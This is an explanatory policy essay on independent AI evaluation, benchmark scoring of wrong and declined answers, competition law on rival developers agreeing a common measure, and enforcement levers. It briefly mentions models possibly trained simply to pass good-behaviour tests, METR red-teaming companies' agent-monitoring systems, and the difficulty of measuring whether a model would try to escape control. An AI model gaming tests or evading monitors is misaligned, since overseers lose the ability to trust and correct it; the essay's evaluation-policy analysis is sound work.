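Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, and it decides which information belongs in them. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared in November, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers.

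METR was allowed to reveal that this had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This was an improvement on its earlier work with several companies for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Any company could withdraw from that report partway through, and METR noted redactions explicitly only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Readers of the November assessment must still largely trust METR's account of how the evidence supports the conclusions.

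OpenAI's evaluators have similar limits. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused.

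Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential. This right protects readers from false confidence, but it doesn't give them the missing evidence.

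A scoring body can keep its questions secret and still publish how many a released model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined. Companies have good reasons to protect training methods and security weaknesses, but those reasons don't apply to these three figures, so the body should not let developers remove or delay them. Developers could have a few days to report technical faults, and the body would decide whether to rerun the test.

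### Why access is not enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access alone does not produce sound evidence, and asks how to make the results of access arrangements useful. At a conference in October, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. She added that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one with better supporting software, so two evaluators with full access could still reach different rankings.

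Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports for NPR that there are many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, is blunter about the science in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She calls the study of whether humans could lose control of AI "nascent", to put it generously, and sees no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether training has simply taught the models to pass them.

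Access still helps evaluators find particular faults. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and three weeks attacking OpenAI's with a researcher from another organisation. Both exercises found new weaknesses. An exercise like this succeeds if it finds one weakness, but ranking companies requires the same measurement from each of them.

Factual questions are much easier in this respect, because they have answer keys and Artificial Analysis already applies one scoring rule to many companies' models. The remaining disagreements are over the penalty, the prompt and what counts as an abstention. One evaluator can settle these without other evaluators or inside access to a company. If developers settle them together, competition law applies.

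### When rivals may agree on a common measure

Developers advertise benchmark scores, so an agreement to change them would be a joint commercial decision by competitors. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements between competitors on prices or output without asking whether they did any harm. They usually judge a joint technical standard by the "rule of reason", which has three steps:

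1. The challenger shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The companies show that it has a benefit, such as letting buyers compare products.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that the companies could have got the benefit in a less harmful way.

The procedure for setting a standard matters a great deal in competition law. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on whether the US model code for electrical wiring should approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Makers of steel conduit had recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court let a verdict against a steel company stand, reasoning that private standards can help competition only if their procedures keep interested members from biasing them.

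The organisation that hosts the process can be liable too. In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers after volunteers on one of its committees had used its name to suggest that a competitor's boiler device was unsafe. Since 2004 a federal law has given standards organisations some protection if their procedures are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. Courts must judge their standards work by the rule of reason, and organisations that notify the government don't face the usual triple damages. This protection does not cover the companies that take part. A separate law can limit damages for companies in joint research ventures that file similar notices, as MLCommons does.

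In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU prohibits agreements that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines explain that a standard will normally be lawful if:

- anyone affected can take part in writing it;
- the procedure is transparent;
- nobody has to comply with it;
- everyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

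Companies that miss one of these conditions have not necessarily broken the law, but they lose this reassurance and have to defend the agreement on its effects.

Two European cases against car makers show what kinds of agreement between competitors can break competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The Commission did not object to the three companies agreeing on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. In 2025 it fined 15 car makers and their trade association about €458 million for a cartel over the recycling of old cars, which included an agreement not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled.

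AI developers could therefore agree on how to count a model's errors, but not on how many to tolerate. It could also be illegal for them to agree to stop advertising a figure that some of them want to use, even if they think the figure is misleading.

### A pact to switch on one date

Suppose five developers agree to replace accuracy, from 1 September, with a score that deducts points for wrong answers. Their agreement contains several promises with very different legal risks. The table applies the general rules above, but a court would also look at the companies' market power and their reasons for agreeing.

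| Promise | Risk | How to make it safer |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same definitions of correct, wrong and declined answers | Low | Publish a draft and let anyone comment |
| Publish the new score from 1 September | Low if voluntary | Let any developer start earlier, later or never |
| Use a particular error penalty | Moderate, because it can push a rival down the ranking | Have a neutral convener choose it, or publish scores at several penalties |
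| Share results for unreleased models while testing the rule | High, because they reveal future products | Test released models, or send results only to the convener |
| Stop publishing accuracy | High, as in the recycling case | Let each developer decide what to advertise |
| Withhold models from leaderboards that keep the old score | High, because it is a joint boycott | Leave it out |
| Delay products, fix prices or limit how far to reduce errors | Almost certainly illegal | Leave it out |

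The convener is most useful for choosing the penalty and handling confidential results. It should be able to decide without the developers' votes, and should hear from smaller companies and users as well as the five. MLCommons has open working groups and peer review among competitors, but its members vote on its work, so it would need an independent panel to choose the penalty. A government agency could convene the talks, but its encouragement would not make an otherwise illegal agreement lawful. The Supreme Court settled this in 1940, when it rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known of their scheme to raise petrol prices.

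Developers want a common date for switching to the new score because whoever switches first would appear to fall behind. The date matters less if each developer publishes the new score next to accuracy, since readers can still compare it with rivals that report only accuracy. Publishing both scores also carries little legal risk.

A leaderboard owner that changes its own ranking, as Artificial Analysis did, has made no agreement, so these rules on agreements don't apply. The rules would apply if several leaderboard owners agreed to change their rankings together, because they compete for readers and customers. Those owners would need to follow the same open procedure as the developers.

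### What could make developers comply

A lawful, independent standard may still have no effect if developers can ignore it. Five levers are available:

| Lever | What a developer risks | How it could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion in leaderboards | A lower rank or none | Advertise its place on another leaderboard |
| Conference and journal rules | Rejection of its paper | Announce the result on its own website |
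| Procurement | Loss of a contract | Sell to less demanding buyers |
| Audit requirements | A critical report, or penalties where a law provides them | Keep scoring outside the audit's scope |
| Consumer-protection law | An investigation and a binding order | Make claims that are true but incomplete |

Leaderboards are the quickest enforcement tool to use. A leaderboard's owner can require developers that submit results to include wrong and declined answers, and can usually test released models that nobody submits. A leaderboard's influence depends on its audience, so a requirement shared by several prominent leaderboards would be harder to avoid.

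**Conferences and journals.** In 2004 a group of rival medical journals, all leading titles, announced that they would publish a clinical trial only if its organisers had registered it publicly. Between May and October 2005, as the deadline passed, the number of trials on the US government's register rose from 13,153 to 22,714. AI conferences could follow this encouraging precedent by refusing benchmark papers that don't report wrong answers and abstentions separately. This would change how researchers design new tests, but AI companies don't need a journal's approval to release a model, whereas drug companies need published trials to persuade doctors.

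Buyers can ask for more than a regulator could easily require of everyone. A July 2025 executive order on the language models that US federal agencies buy includes a principle that models should "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", but it sets no test for this. An agency could add one by asking bidders for their correct, wrong and declined answers on the same private questions, then applying a penalty that suits the work. Agencies would choose different penalties, so procurement is better for spreading a common reporting format than a single penalty, L.

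The main current example of AI audit commitments in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Transluce's six weeks start in early December and will end shortly before the standards are due.

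As far as anyone has disclosed, the accord prescribes no scoring rule. Internal controls are a company's procedures, such as who must approve a release, so an auditor could find them in order even if the company's model guesses constantly. The standards could still help if they required developers to keep every benchmark answer and let auditors check published scores against those answers. The accord lacks the force of US laboratory licensing or of the EU's legal duty to evaluate the most powerful models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. An auditor's approval of a misleading score would be an example.

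**Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Neither report indicates that the FTC is prescribing a scoring rule or investigating benchmark scores.

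In 2025 the FTC alleged that Workado had advertised software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing on general text found 53%. The resulting order required Workado to have reliable evidence for any future claim about effectiveness.

A Texas case was even more relevant to the problem of guessing because it concerned an advertised hallucination rate. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' records, and claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing, but Texas reached a settlement with it in 2024 without having to choose a scoring rule. The company agreed either to explain what any such figure in its advertising means and how it was calculated, or to have an independent auditor substantiate its claims.

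These cases concern figures that officials believed to be wrong. But an accuracy score can be correct and still omit what a customer needs to know. GPT-5.5's record accuracy on AA-Omniscience, for example, didn't show how often the model answered wrongly. US law can treat a half-truth as deceptive if it leaves out something important to buyers. However, a regulator would have to prove that customers were likely to be misled, and a company could reply that everyone in the industry reports accuracy. That defence would weaken once a recognised standard required wrong answers to be reported alongside correct ones.
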